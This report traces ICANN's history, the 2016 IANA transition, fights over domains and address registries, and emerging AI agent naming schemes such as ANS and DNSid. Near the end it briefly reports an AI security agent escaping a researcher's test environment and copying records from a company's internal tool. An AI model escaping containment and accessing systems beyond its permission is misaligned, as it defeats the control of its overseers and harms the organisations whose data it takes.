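ICANN did the work under the IANA contract without charging the government. Requests to change the root zone went from ICANN to Verisign, which had bought Network Solutions in 2000. The process was much the same as today's, except that the government had to approve changes before Verisign made them. According to a presentation by NTIA (2014), the agency verified that ICANN had followed the agreed policies and procedures, then authorised Verisign to make the change.

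NTIA described its role as clerical and "judgment free" about content. It had no seat on ICANN's board and did not write the policy on new domains. NTIA (2015) added that it had never had contractual power to regulate ICANN in the traditional sense.

One critic, however, argued in CircleID's *NTIA Reveals How It Manages the Root Zone* that NTIA could ignore or alter whatever ICANN sent, or bypass ICANN and instruct Verisign directly. The critic also believed that NTIA had already overruled ICANN about .us, the United States' own domain, and warned that Congress or a president could order it to do so again.

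NTIA's description fits how it usually behaved, and there is no well-known case of it refusing a change that ICANN had approved for another country. The critic's description is closer to the text of the agreements, because Amendment 11 required a US official's direction for every change and did not limit the reasons for withholding it. A foreign government worried about a future crisis would care more about what the United States could do than about what it had done.

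The government also had influence through its choice of contractor. Intellectual Property Watch's *US Will Not Give Up Oversight Of Internet Domain Name Root Zone* (2008) noted that ICANN might lose the IANA contract and would then have to apply to a new operator for changes. This nearly became a real possibility in March 2012, when NTIA cancelled a tender because no bid met its requirements. ICANN, the existing contractor, won the second round that July. NTIA could also write to ICANN with its views, as it did in 2005 about a proposed .xxx domain.

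Most of the daily effects were less dramatic. According to notes from a later review at ICANN, NTIA would not let IANA publish instructions for its users because the contract had no clause providing for them, so ICANN had to get one added.

### Why the United States let go

The September 2000 deadline passed without a handover. The Heritage Foundation's *Stakeholder Perspectives on the IANA Transition* attributes the repeated delays to the value people saw in American influence and to doubts about whether ICANN could do the job unsupervised. ICANN did little to calm these doubts. In 2002 its president, Stuart Lynn, called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it. The Commerce Department then extended the memorandum by three years, as Mark (2003) reported in *Commerce Grants ICANN Another Three Years*. By 2005 the department had stopped talking about withdrawing. CircleID's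 *The US Department of Commerce, the DNS Root, and ICANN* quotes its statement that the United States would "maintain its historic role" in authorising changes to the root.

That statement came between the two meetings of the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Many governments at the summit objected that a California nonprofit shouldn't be making public policy for the internet, which they said belonged to sovereign states. They also objected that the United States had a power over ICANN that no other state had. Meeting the first objection would have required more government control of the root, but the United States could meet the second by giving up its own control. The summit resolved neither objection, but it created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting with no power to make decisions.

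Mueller argues in a keynote published by the Internet Governance Project (2024) that two events then made the matter urgent. At an ITU conference in Dubai in December 2012, the United States resisted any expansion of government power over the internet, while other governments repeatedly pointed out its own power over ICANN. Then in June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how extensively the agency was collecting data from the internet.

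The root had little to do with this surveillance, since authorising a new server for .fr would not have helped anyone read French email. But the disclosures made it much harder to present the United States as a neutral steward, and in October 2013 the heads of ICANN and other internet bodies called for a faster end to its special role. In the interview with Hendrix, Mueller says that the 2012 conflict had already persuaded the administration and that Snowden added to the pressure. Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*, a summary of Mueller's 2025 book on the subject, gives the disclosures more weight.

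Governments often delegate work to international bodies, but they usually keep the right to take it back, which the United States gave up with the root. *Multistakeholder Regulation and the Future of the Internet* (Raustiala, 2023) argues that this was a strategy to keep the root away from the ITU and similar organisations. This explanation fits the two objections at the UN summit. As long as the United States kept its veto, other governments could reasonably ask for one too. A delegation that Washington could revoke would not have answered the objections.

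### Conditions, proposals and delays

On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to hand over its role, and asked ICANN to organise the drafting of a plan. The plan needed broad support and had to meet four conditions:

- support the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments take part together;
- keep the DNS secure, stable and resilient;
- meet the needs of the people and organisations that use IANA's services;
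- keep the internet open.

NTIA also ruled out any plan that would give its role to a government or an intergovernmental organisation.

Some of those who welcomed the news seem to have misunderstood it. Scoop's *UN Officials Applaud United States Intent to Transition Oversight* (2014) reported that UN officials saw a major step towards the multilateral governance that the UN had long advocated, although NTIA had just excluded something close to that. Best Bits, a coalition of civil society groups, welcomed the end of one government's special position and asked for full involvement of civil society. Mueller was more wary of ICANN, writing in CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions* (2014) that it wanted autonomy like any other organisation and that others in the internet community would have to keep it in check.

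IANA has three groups of customers. Each wrote its own proposal, and a committee called the ICG combined them into the *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal*. According to that document, the engineers who set internet protocols were satisfied with the existing arrangements and wanted them to continue. The regional address registries had their own organisations, which could sign an agreement with ICANN and end it if the service was poor. The domain name groups had a harder problem because they made their policies inside ICANN and had no separate body that could hold it to a contract.

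The transition proposal did not create another government-style authoriser. NTIA's own authorisation step would be "removed and not replaced", according to the chart NTIA used to compare the proposal with the conditions it had set. A second group worked on ICANN's bylaws, because many participants and the US government would not accept ICANN's independence without stronger accountability.

NTIA had expected to let the contract expire in September 2015, but the work took longer than planned, and that August NTIA extended the contract by a year. It could have extended it as far as September 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* (2015). NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Assessment Report* dates ICANN's submission of the finished plan to 10 March 2016. In June, NTIA found that the plan met the conditions.

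### Opposition in Congress and in court

Opponents in Congress had begun trying to block or delay the handover much earlier. The spending law for 2015 barred NTIA from using its funds to give up responsibility for the DNS (Congressional Research Service, 2015). A separate bill, the DOTCOM Act, would have delayed the handover until Congress's auditor had studied it. The House passed an amended version in June 2015, but the Senate did not.

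Opponents of the transfer argued that without US protection, China, Russia or Iran might gain influence over the root and use it for censorship. The Obama administration replied that an independent ICANN would be better protected, because other governments could no longer cite American control as a reason for wanting control themselves.

The opponents' case is hard to reconcile with NTIA's view that its work was clerical. If NTIA only checked paperwork, ending that check would add little risk to the root. The opponents had a better argument about NTIA's unused powers. NTIA could refuse a change or move the contract to another operator, and the threat of either might deter a takeover. But those were the powers other governments most resented.

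The transfer also raised a constitutional question, because only Congress can dispose of federal property. Members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the government owned the root zone file or the DNS. GAO concluded that neither was likely to be government property, according to the Benton Institute's *Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight*.

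In September 2016 Senator Ted Cruz, supported by Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, tried to stop the handover with a clause in a temporary spending bill, but Congress passed the bill without it. On 28 September the attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued in a federal court in Texas. They argued that the government was giving away property without Congress's permission and that an unsupervised ICANN could restrict speech. On 30 September the judge refused to block the handover, and the contract expired that night. Mueller notes that this was 16 years after the White Paper's deadline.

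### What replaced the contract

Most of the people doing the work stayed the same. ICANN had set up an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), to perform the IANA functions under contract. PTI is legally separate, but ICANN is its only member and appoints a majority of its five directors. A committee of PTI's customers checks its performance every month. Verisign continues to edit the root zone, now under an agreement with ICANN. ICANN's board must approve any major change to how the root works.

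Nobody now checks each routine change to the root on behalf of the public, but a body called the Empowered Community can act against ICANN if it misbehaves. ICANN's bylaws created this body from five groups within ICANN, which represent generic domains, country domains, address registries, individual users and governments. It is a legal association under California law, so it can take ICANN to court to enforce its rights.

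The Empowered Community can reject ICANN's budget or strategic plan if four of its five groups agree and no more than one objects. ICANN then has to operate on a caretaker budget while it prepares another. The same majority can remove the entire board. A group can remove a director it nominated if three-quarters of the group agree after a public discussion, and three groups together can remove most other directors. ICANN also needs the consent of three groups to change its "fundamental" bylaws, which contain these powers.

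Governments have one of the five votes, through their advisory committee. If the other groups challenge a board decision that was based on the governments' unanimous advice, the governments lose their vote on that challenge, so that they can't both shape a decision and protect it.

Anyone materially harmed by a decision that breaks ICANN's bylaws or articles of incorporation can also ask for an independent review by three outside arbitrators. Such reviews existed before 2016, but ICANN had treated them as advice. The new bylaws make the results binding, as far as the law allows. The arbitrators decide only whether ICANN broke its own rules, not, for example, whether it chose the best registry for .shop.

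The last safeguard is the right to move the IANA functions elsewhere. For domain names this is a long process:

1. A review finds that PTI has a serious problem and that the normal remedies have failed.
2. The bodies that represent generic and country domains both vote, by large majorities, to set up a working group on separation.
3. The working group recommends a course of action, which could be a new operator.
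4. The same two bodies, ICANN's board and the Empowered Community approve the recommendation.

The protocol engineers can leave much more easily. Their 2000 agreement with ICANN lets either side cancel with six months' notice. The address registries can also end their contract. Either group's departure would cause less trouble because both already run their own organisations.

dotmagazine (2022) describes the global internet community as the steward of the IANA functions since 2016. This is accurate as a statement of intent, but the five groups that hold the formal powers all work inside ICANN, and many of their active members earn a living from the industry that it governs. Ordinary users have one voice in five and few reasons to follow its budget. The thresholds also make the strongest powers difficult to use, and by 2025 the Empowered Community had never removed the board. NTIA was less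 representative, but it could have replaced the IANA operator by itself.

Mueller nevertheless thinks the story has a "moderately happy ending". He criticises ICANN's slow and cumbersome policymaking but considers the present system clearly better than the alternatives.

### What still ties the root to the United States

As of late 2026, no government approves changes to the root zone. When Verisign first signed the root, it followed testing requirements set by the Commerce Department. ICANN has since changed the root key twice without needing the department's permission.

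But ICANN and PTI are still California corporations and have to obey American courts and sanctions. ICANN cannot move its legal home unless the Empowered Community approves new articles of incorporation. Verisign and most of the root server operators are also American. The handover ended a contract that applied only to the root, but these organisations are still subject to the laws that apply to any American organisation.

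Verisign still has one agreement with the government. According to NTIA's *Verisign Cooperative Agreement*, an October 2016 amendment released the company from its root duties after the handover, but the Commerce Department still oversees some matters concerning .com. The agreement's current terms, set in 2018, allow Verisign to raise the wholesale price by up to 7% a year in four years out of every six. This oversight does not give the department a say in what goes into the root zone.

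Both the United States and the European Union have since looked for new ways to regulate the same infrastructure. In the 2024 keynote, Mueller described a US law on reporting cyberattacks that would initially have covered IANA and the root servers. ICANN asked for an exemption, and the government seemed receptive. The EU's NIS 2 cybersecurity rules also cover DNS registries and registrars. A government can influence the root without a contract with ICANN if it can regulate the companies and institutions that run it.

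## What happened when people tried to use internet registries as leverage?

Governments, creditors and rival businesses have all tried to get what they wanted by pressuring the organisations that run registries. The best-known American attempt concerned .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography.

### Washington and .xxx

ICM Registry, a Florida company, applied for .xxx in 2004, and on 1 June 2005 ICANN's board voted to negotiate a contract. Conservative Christian groups in the United States campaigned against the domain, and the Commerce Department received nearly 6,000 letters and emails. On 11 August the head of NTIA asked ICANN to allow more time for objections. The chair of the Governmental Advisory Committee, through which governments advise ICANN's board, also asked for a delay.

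NTIA's letter contained no threat, but ICANN knew that NTIA could still keep any new domain out of the root. The board postponed its decision, then rejected the contract in May 2006 and again in March 2007. The board said that ICM lacked the adult industry's support and that the contract might draw ICANN into supervising content.

ICM asked for an independent review in 2008. In February 2010 the arbitrators ruled for ICM by two to one, because the board had already accepted in 2005 that the application met its criteria and could not fairly reverse that decision. The ruling was advisory, but the board approved .xxx in March 2011, although several governments still objected. The domain entered the root that April. NTIA's head told the European Commission that the United States disagreed with ICANN's decision but would not overrule it.

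The US government therefore never used its veto, even against a domain it opposed. Its letter may have had more effect than the veto. ICM waited almost six years for a domain that the board had provisionally accepted, but other governments had also objected, and nobody can say how the board would have voted without American pressure.

### Creditors and Iran's domain

A group of American creditors tried a more direct method on 24 June 2014, when they served writs on ICANN to seize the domains of Iran, Syria and North Korea (.ir, .sy and .kp), along with the three countries' IP addresses. They planned to sell or license the right to run the domains. The creditors were victims of terrorist attacks and their relatives, who had won judgments against the three countries but could not collect the money. Three of the judgments were for more than $300 million each.

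A federal court in Washington cancelled the writs that November, on the ground that local law did not let creditors seize a country domain. The appeal court reached the same result on 2 August 2016 by a different route. In the D.C. Circuit's *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), the judges assumed, without deciding, that the domains were property in which the three states had some interest. They then relied on a clause that lets a court protect people who are not liable for the debt. Taking .ir as their example, they described three kinds of harm:

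1. A change to the root would send queries for .ir to the creditors' server, but it would not move the list of names registered under .ir. Iran's registry kept that list abroad, and no American court could make the registry hand it over. Existing .ir names would stop working for anyone who relied on the root.
2. Iran could order its internet providers to ignore the change and keep using the old server. If its trading partners did the same, one .ir address could lead to different sites in different countries.
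3. Other countries might abandon ICANN altogether. The creditors had themselves argued that ICANN held its position only because the global community allowed it to.

The judges cited Mueller's work on what a rival root would need to succeed, and thought a forced transfer of three countries' domains could be enough. The US government supported ICANN.

An American court, applying an American statute, let Iran keep its domain, but the judges did not say that the root was beyond their reach. Corwin, in *Court of Appeals Avoids “Doomsday Effect” in Iran ccTLD Decision*, reads the opinion as leaning towards the view that a domain can be seizable property, although the judges expressly left the question open. Their fear of a split root is a persuasive reason not to seize a domain that a government would fight to keep, but a much weaker reason not to seize an obscure generic domain that belongs to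 a bankrupt company.

### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Fedorov, asked ICANN for "strict sanctions" against Russia through the DNS (Fedorov, 2022). Digital Watch's *Ukraine asks ICANN to cut Russia off from the domain space* lists the measures, which included revoking .ru, .рф and .su, helping to cancel the security certificates of sites under them, and shutting down the root servers in Russia. Ukraine also asked RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, to withdraw Russian networks' IP addresses.

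ICANN refused Ukraine's request two days later. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*, ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that the organization had "no sanction-levying authority" and that its mission did not include punishment. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* adds that Ukraine arguably overestimated ICANN's power. For example, ICANN doesn't issue security certificates and runs only one of the 13 named root servers. RIPE NCC also declined. Curran (2022), in *ICANN Response*, cites an earlier RIPE NCC board resolution that wars and political disputes should not affect people's means of communication.

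Not everyone accepted this as neutrality. Oksana Prykhodko, a Ukrainian participant in ICANN, wrote from Kyiv during the bombing that Elon Musk had sent satellite terminals for the city's shelters while ICANN and RIPE NCC had given no real support (quoted in Teelucksingh, 2022, *UA asking ICANN to introduce sanctions targeting Russian Federation’s access*).

Companies and individuals meanwhile looked for ways to act without the root. Murphy (2022) reports that the registrars Namecheap, IONOS, GoDaddy and 101domain restricted their Russian business. In March, 36 technology policy veterans, including current and former ICANN directors, proposed a separate list of sanctioned domains and addresses that networks could choose to block. Such a list could single out a military or propaganda site, whereas deleting .ru would have cut foreign readers off from every site under it, including those of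 Russians who opposed the war. Russia had already passed a law in 2019 to set up its own national DNS.

Mueller counts the refusal as evidence that ICANN has been neutral since it left US control, according to Georgia Tech. Ukraine's request did test that neutrality, because sympathy for Ukraine was strong in the countries where most of ICANN's staff lived. But Ukraine had no legal power over ICANN. An American sanctions order covering Russia's root entries would have been a much harder test, since ICANN and Verisign would have had to obey it, challenge it or obtain an exemption.

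### The review that ICANN lost

The dispute over .africa began as a contest between two applicants. Sophia Bekele, an Ethiopian-born entrepreneur, founded DotConnectAfrica in 2008 to apply for the domain. The African Union Commission, the African Union's secretariat, endorsed the plan in 2009 but withdrew its support the next year and invited competing bids. DotConnectAfrica called the process a sham and boycotted it. ZACR, a South African registry, was the only bidder and won. DotConnectAfrica and ZACR both applied to ICANN in 2012, under rules that required support from 60% of the region's governments.

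The California Court of Appeal's *DotConnectAfrica Trust v. Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2021) gives the fullest account of what followed. In April 2013 the Governmental Advisory Committee advised ICANN to stop DotConnectAfrica's application and gave no reason. Its chair later called this "creative ambiguity". ICANN followed the advice in June, and DotConnectAfrica asked for an independent review in October.

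The Independent Review Process panel's *Final Declaration* (2015) records ICANN's defence that African governments had every right to prefer one applicant, and that the arbitrators could review only the board's conduct, not the governments'. The arbitrators agreed with DotConnectAfrica that the board had broken ICANN's bylaws. They found that the board should at least have investigated before rejecting the application, according to Domain Incite's *New gTLD program thrown into chaos as ICANN loses .africa case*. *ICANN Accountability Deficits Revealed in .AFRICA Panel Ruling*, from NCUC, a group that represents noncommercial users within ICANN, puts the cost at more than $400,000.

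DotConnectAfrica won back its place in the process, but ICANN resumed the evaluation and rejected its application again because all 55 African Union members apparently supported ZACR. DotConnectAfrica then sued in Los Angeles. The court refused to freeze the award of .africa, and CircleID's *ICANN to Push Ahead With New .africa TLD Despite Ongoing Court Case* (2017) reports that ICANN proceeded with ZACR in February 2017.

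The lawsuit failed because it contradicted what DotConnectAfrica had argued in the review. ICANN required all applicants to give up their right to sue. DotConnectAfrica had told the arbitrators that this left it with no other forum, and had gained procedural advantages as a result. The California courts held that it could not then take the opposite position by suing, and the appeal court confirmed this in September 2021, nine years after the application.

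Bekele, who has an obvious interest in the matter, argues in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that the case was typical. Dot Registry won another review, and ICANN had to pay it $235,000 but still refused its applications for .inc, .llc and .llp. Namecheap won on transparency, but the contracts it had challenged stayed in force.

The .africa case is weaker evidence of a missing remedy than Bekele suggests. DotConnectAfrica lacked the government support that the rules required, so a fair evaluation would probably have reached the same result. By contrast, ICM, whose application the board had already accepted, did get its domain after winning its case. The stronger complaint is that governments advised blocking DotConnectAfrica without giving a reason, the board accepted the advice without investigating, and DotConnectAfrica needed two years of arbitration to establish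 that this broke ICANN's own rules.

### The sale of .org

In November 2019 the Internet Society announced it would sell Public Interest Registry, the nonprofit that runs .org, to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Charities, which held many of the roughly 10 million .org names, feared higher prices and weaker protection against censorship, especially because ICANN had removed the limit on .org prices a few months earlier.

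The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. ICANN spent months asking questions and considering objections. On 15 April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged it to refuse. His letter carried weight because the attorney general supervises the state's charities, including ICANN, and he made clear that his office might take action. The board delayed its vote, then refused consent on 30 April. It objected that a registry with a public-interest mission would have to serve investors instead, and that the deal would burden it with $360 million of debt.

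Many people who cared about .org welcomed the result, and the board had its own good reasons to refuse. But a state official had pressured the coordinator of a global namespace less than four years after the US government gave up its contract, and no other country had an official with the same authority. Georgia Tech reports that Mueller, who generally defends ICANN's independence, thinks the affair raises questions about ICANN's accountability and the influence of US jurisdiction.

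### AFRINIC

The longest of these disputes is about addresses. AFRINIC, a company in Mauritius, is the only registry that allocates IP addresses in Africa and the Indian Ocean region. Between 2013 and 2016 it issued 6,291,456 of them to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company belonging to the address broker Lu Heng, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry*. Registries charge members fees but don't sell addresses at the market price. By 2021 IPv4 addresses, the older type, were so scarce that Cloud Innovation's would have been worth well over $100 million. The company mostly leases them to others. CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa*, from November 2026, links it to 81% of the AFRINIC IPv4 addresses that researchers detected outside the continent.

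AFRINIC accused Cloud Innovation of breaching its registration agreement in a letter of 10 March 2021, as its then chief executive explained to members (Kayihura (2022), in *Cloud Innovation Ltd vs AFRINIC (SCR 5C/30/21) Court Update*). It moved to take the addresses back, and Cloud Innovation went to court in Mauritius. The company obtained an order that blocked the recovery. In July it had AFRINIC's bank accounts frozen, using a procedure that a claimant can start at its own risk before the court has decided who is right. ISPA's *AFRINIC crisis meeting presentation* (2025) calls AFRINIC's decision to pursue the company a "big mistake", because the registry was already dealing with an internal corruption scandal. (ISPA is South Africa's association of internet providers.)

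AFRINIC and Cloud Innovation each won some rulings. AFRINIC defeated an appeal in February 2022. That July, Lu (2022) announced in *Update on ruling by Supreme Court of Mauritius* that a judge had found Cloud Innovation's lawsuits were not vexatious. But AFRINIC lost its ability to govern itself while the cases continued. Vacancies left its board without a quorum in 2022, lawsuits blocked elections to fill the empty seats, and a court ruled that the remaining directors could not make decisions, even to appoint a chief executive.

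On 12 September 2023 the court put AFRINIC under a receiver, an outside manager who was supposed to hold elections within six months. Voting did not begin until June 2025, after the court had replaced the receiver. ICANN asked the court to replace the committee that had selected the candidates. The judge held that ICANN had no standing and criticised it for obstructing the election. The Internet Governance Project agreed with the judge in *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AfriNIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025), calling ICANN's intervention a "lamentable over-reach", and hoped that a fair election would now follow.

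ISPA's *July 2025 AFRINIC crisis meeting* (2025) reports that in AFRINIC's election on 23 June, one party claimed authority to vote for nearly half of the members. At least some of the documents behind that claim appeared to be fraudulent. One member who came to vote in person found that someone else was already voting on their behalf. The receiver annulled the election two days later.

In July, Cloud Innovation asked the court to dissolve AFRINIC and appoint a liquidator of the company's choice, as AFRINIC's *Communiqué* (2025) confirmed. The company argued that a supervised handover was the only way to protect networks that depend on the registry. ISPA feared that liquidation would tie up the remaining free addresses, forcing African operators to lease addresses from brokers. On 18 July, the prime minister of Mauritius ordered an investigation under a law that protected AFRINIC from liquidation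 while the investigation lasted. In September, members finally elected a board in an online vote that banned proxies.

The receivership still hadn't ended in the second half of 2026. The receiver had applied to leave on 8 October 2025, but Cloud Innovation objected. The board needed the receiver's consent when it chose Mike Silber as chief executive in August 2026, according to Domain Brief's *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer* (2026). Silber, a lawyer who spent nine years on ICANN's board, is due to start in January 2027.

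AFRINIC and Cloud Innovation also disagree about whether Cloud Innovation is a full member of AFRINIC under company law or only a customer with some voting rights. Full members may be able to appoint directors. The two sides rely on different rulings, issued eight days apart in June 2025 (Nkosi, 2026, *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*). Mauritius's company registrar recorded Cloud Innovation as a member in October 2026, and the receiver demanded that the entry be removed. The dispute was still open in early December (Williams, 2026, *Cloud Innovation says Mauritius register lists it as AFRINIC member*).

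The petition to dissolve AFRINIC may return to court in February 2027, although no published order sets that date. AFRINIC (2026) announced that on 14 May 2026 the court had allowed ICANN to join the case, 11 months after a judge turned ICANN away in the election dispute. In CircleID's *The Cavalry Has Finally Arrived*, the network engineer Amin Dayekh welcomes the decision and proposes that the rules for regional registries give ICANN and the other registries a recognised basis for intervening when a lawsuit threatens a regional registry. Such a rule would not bind a national court, but it might help ICANN show that it has an interest in the case.

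AFRINIC's basic services kept running throughout. In its annual report for 2025, AFRINIC credits its staff with keeping operations going for more than three years without a chief executive or a board able to make decisions. Revenue held steady at about $6.3 million. The receiver continued to approve new allocations, though Cloud Innovation is contesting those too. Networks across Africa stayed online because they don't need to consult the registry to send traffic. But members could not replace the people in charge, and they had no second African registry to move to. AFRINIC says it spent millions of dollars on legal fees.

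### Good rules or a narrow job?

Defenders of ICANN can point out that nobody in these disputes managed to remove a country's domain from the root or transfer that domain to an enemy. Critics answer that applicants spent years fighting over decisions ICANN had made badly, and that American courts and officials still had special influence over the outcome. Both are right, because they are mostly describing different kinds of decision.

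The requests about Iran and Russia fell outside ICANN's ordinary work, but its existing rules let it refuse them without judging Iran's debts or Russia's war. ICANN takes its country codes from an outside list, and before transferring a code it expects the new manager to show local support and a plan for keeping existing names working. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on that transfer process when it ruled against Iran's creditors.

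With .xxx, .africa and .org, ICANN had to judge whether an industry supported a domain, how much weight to give governments' objections, and whether a buyer would be a suitable owner. None of these questions could be settled clerically, so letters from governments could influence the result. ICANN looked much less neutral in these cases, although its bylaws were broadly similar. This suggests that the root stayed out of politics more because the job was narrow than because the rules were good. Despite her criticism of ICANN, Bekele also thinks it was wise to coordinate the address book and leave content alone.

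A narrow job wasn't enough to protect AFRINIC, however. It also keeps a technical record, but it had to judge whether one member, Cloud Innovation, was using its addresses properly. Those addresses were worth so much money that Cloud Innovation had good reason to spend heavily on lawyers, while the harm from a weakened registry was spread across thousands of networks that each had much less at stake. The root is better protected against this sort of pressure. Removing .ru or transferring .ir would immediately have harmed millions of people and given a government reason to break away, so any such proposal attracts powerful opponents. Taking back one company's addresses mainly hurts that company, and AFRINIC had to fight Cloud Innovation in one country's courts while its own bank accounts were frozen.

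## What sits at the top of the AI agent registries now being built?

Nearly all designers of AI agent registries start from the DNS, but they borrow different parts of it. Some give agents ordinary domain names, which leaves ICANN's root at the top. Others want a new namespace with its own root, and a few would have several roots or none. Many of the designs exist mainly as Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for the internet. A draft lapses after six months unless its authors update it, and posting one doesn't mean that the IETF has endorsed it.

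### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS), the design with the most corporate support, came from GoDaddy, the largest domain registrar. On 10 November 2026, ANS became a project of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software and standards. The Linux Foundation counts 11 supporting organisations. 商傳媒's *Linux 基金會推 AI 代理身分標準 攜手 11 家科技巨頭防偽冒* (2026) names Cloudflare, Salesforce and a division of Cisco among them, along with several companies that sell domain names, certificates or DNS services.

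An ANS name joins a version number to a domain, as in ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, set out how an agent gets one:

1. The company running the agent sends a registration authority the agent's domain and version number, at least one address where it offers a service, and a request for a certificate.
2. The authority checks that the company controls the domain.
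3. A private certificate authority issues an identity certificate for that version of the agent. The domain also needs an ordinary web certificate, which the company can supply itself.
4. The registration authority enters the registration in a public log, similar to those of Certificate Transparency.
5. The company publishes DNS records that point to the agent's description and to its log entry.

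A client finds the agent by looking up a record at _ans.payments.example.com, starting from ICANN's root as for any other name. The record gives the protocol the agent uses and the location of its description.

The client then decides how carefully to check. At the "Bronze" level, it checks only the web certificate. At "Silver", it also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in the DNS, which counts only if the domain signs its records. At "Gold", it also confirms that the registration is in the log. The levels describe what the client has checked, so two clients can reach different levels for the same agent.

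Courtney and colleagues illustrate the need for ANS with a payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier. An attacker has registered a domain that resembles the supplier's and obtained a valid web certificate for it. But ANS would not necessarily stop the attack. A basic registration proves only that the applicant controls a domain, so the attacker could register the lookalike with ANS and pass even the Gold checks. Evidence of a company's legal identity is optional, so the payment agent is safe only if it requires that evidence or already has the supplier's real domain.

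Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, writes in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that businesses can use ANS to verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. This claim goes further than the draft. The log records which version a company declared and when, but the company could run different code under the same version number. Courtney and colleagues list proof of what code is running as future work.

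Sine also imagines a supplier that buys a procurement agent and quietly steers it towards the supplier's own products. ANS could detect the sale if the domain's registered holder changed or a different company registered the next version. It would probably miss the sale if the supplier bought the whole company behind the agent, because that company would still hold the domain.

ANS handles short-lived copies of an agent more simply. A company running 10,000 copies of one customer service agent at the same address needs only one entry, because the name refers to a version at a domain. But each change to the software needs a new registration. The draft's target for a registration authority is 1,000 registrations an hour. If a million companies each updated one agent a week, they would need about 6,000 registrations an hour, the full capacity of six authorities working at that rate.

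### The new trust anchor inside ANS

ANS needs a new trust anchor for its identity certificates, though not a new root for its names. Industry rules prevent public certificate authorities from putting an ans:// name in a web certificate, so a private authority signs the identity certificates, and clients must accept its key in advance. This part of the design comes from the original paper, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), which made a certificate authority the root of trust.

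GoDaddy already runs a public ANS registry. According to the company's *Discover Verified AI Agents*, GoDaddy's certificate authority signs web certificates for registered agents that don't supply their own, and an "ANS private CA" signs the identity certificates. The public log is at a GoDaddy address. GoDaddy's earlier post *Building trust at internet scale* called the registration authority the "central orchestrator".

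GoDaddy's claim that anyone can verify an agent without depending on it holds only for the log's mathematics, which a client can check by itself. The client still relies on GoDaddy to have properly tested the applicant's control of the domain. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that if one organisation runs both the registration authority and the log, an intruder there could forge entries with no independent check. Their main remedy is to publish the log's fingerprint regularly on an outside ledger. This would expose rewritten or backdated entries, but it would not stop someone from adding a new false one.

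They also plan for many registration authorities, each with its own log and private certificate authority. Clients would download the keys of all the approved authorities from a Federation Registry. Whoever ran that registry would have much the same power as the browser makers who removed DigiNotar from their lists. If the registry's operator dropped an authority, clients would stop accepting the identity certificates of every agent registered there, although the agents' domain names would still work.

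Courtney and colleagues want a standards body to govern this federation, similar to the forum in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules. They leave fees, name allocation, disputes and care of the root keys to a later paper. These were among the questions that caused ICANN the most trouble.

### Smaller additions to the DNS

DNSid addresses the narrower question of which organisation is accountable for an agent. Identity Digital (2026), a company that runs top-level domains, submitted it to the IETF. Under the first draft, *DNSid* (2026), an organisation gives each agent a name, such as agent7.example.com, under a domain it controls. It also publishes a signed record that points to the agent's keys, current status and a log of its history. A relying party can check the signature and follow the pointers to see whether the agent is still active.

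According to TechIntelPro's *Identity Digital Launches DNSid Identity Standard for AI Agents*, DNSid relies on the existing governance of the DNS to keep identifiers unique and does not authenticate agents. A relying party therefore needs another way to confirm that a connecting agent is the one it claims to be. The DNSid draft also describes the log only in the abstract, leaving open who would run it.

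In *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*, Ihsanullah (2026) argues that agents need a durable owner on record because their transactions and other work outlast them. An agent that signs a two-year contract may run for only a few minutes.

A recent break-in shows the gap that both ANS and DNSid are meant to fill. On 30 October 2026 an AI security agent escaped from a researcher's test environment and copied records from an internal tool at WorkOS, a company that sells login software. According to CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*, WorkOS learned who owned the agent only when the researcher read its public notice and came forward. An identifier might have saved a week of investigation, but an escaped agent has no reason to present one. Registration would have helped only if the tool had refused any agent without a valid identifier, and an intruder who gets past a login could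 get past that check too.

Groundmark, a project by Elliot Noss, the former head of the registrar Tucows, and Mark Jeftovic, is designed to work without a registration authority. According to Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, the agent signs each request with a private key, and the matching public key is in the DNS. DNS signatures link that public key to the root. A separate identity service vouches for the operator and must disclose how it checked. Relying parties would presumably choose which identity services to trust, so ICANN's root would be the only thing they all had in common.

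Verisign has concentrated on helping clients find agents. In June 2026, four of its employees proposed two new types of DNS record. An AIINDEX record would list the names of an organisation's agents, and an AIDISCA record for each name would give that agent's protocol, capabilities, address and cryptographic data. A client that knew only example.com could ask for the index, pick an agent and look up its details. Verisign's wider argument for this approach, in CircleID's *Proposed New DNS Resource Record Types for AI Agent Discovery*, is that domain names have identified internet services for more than three decades.

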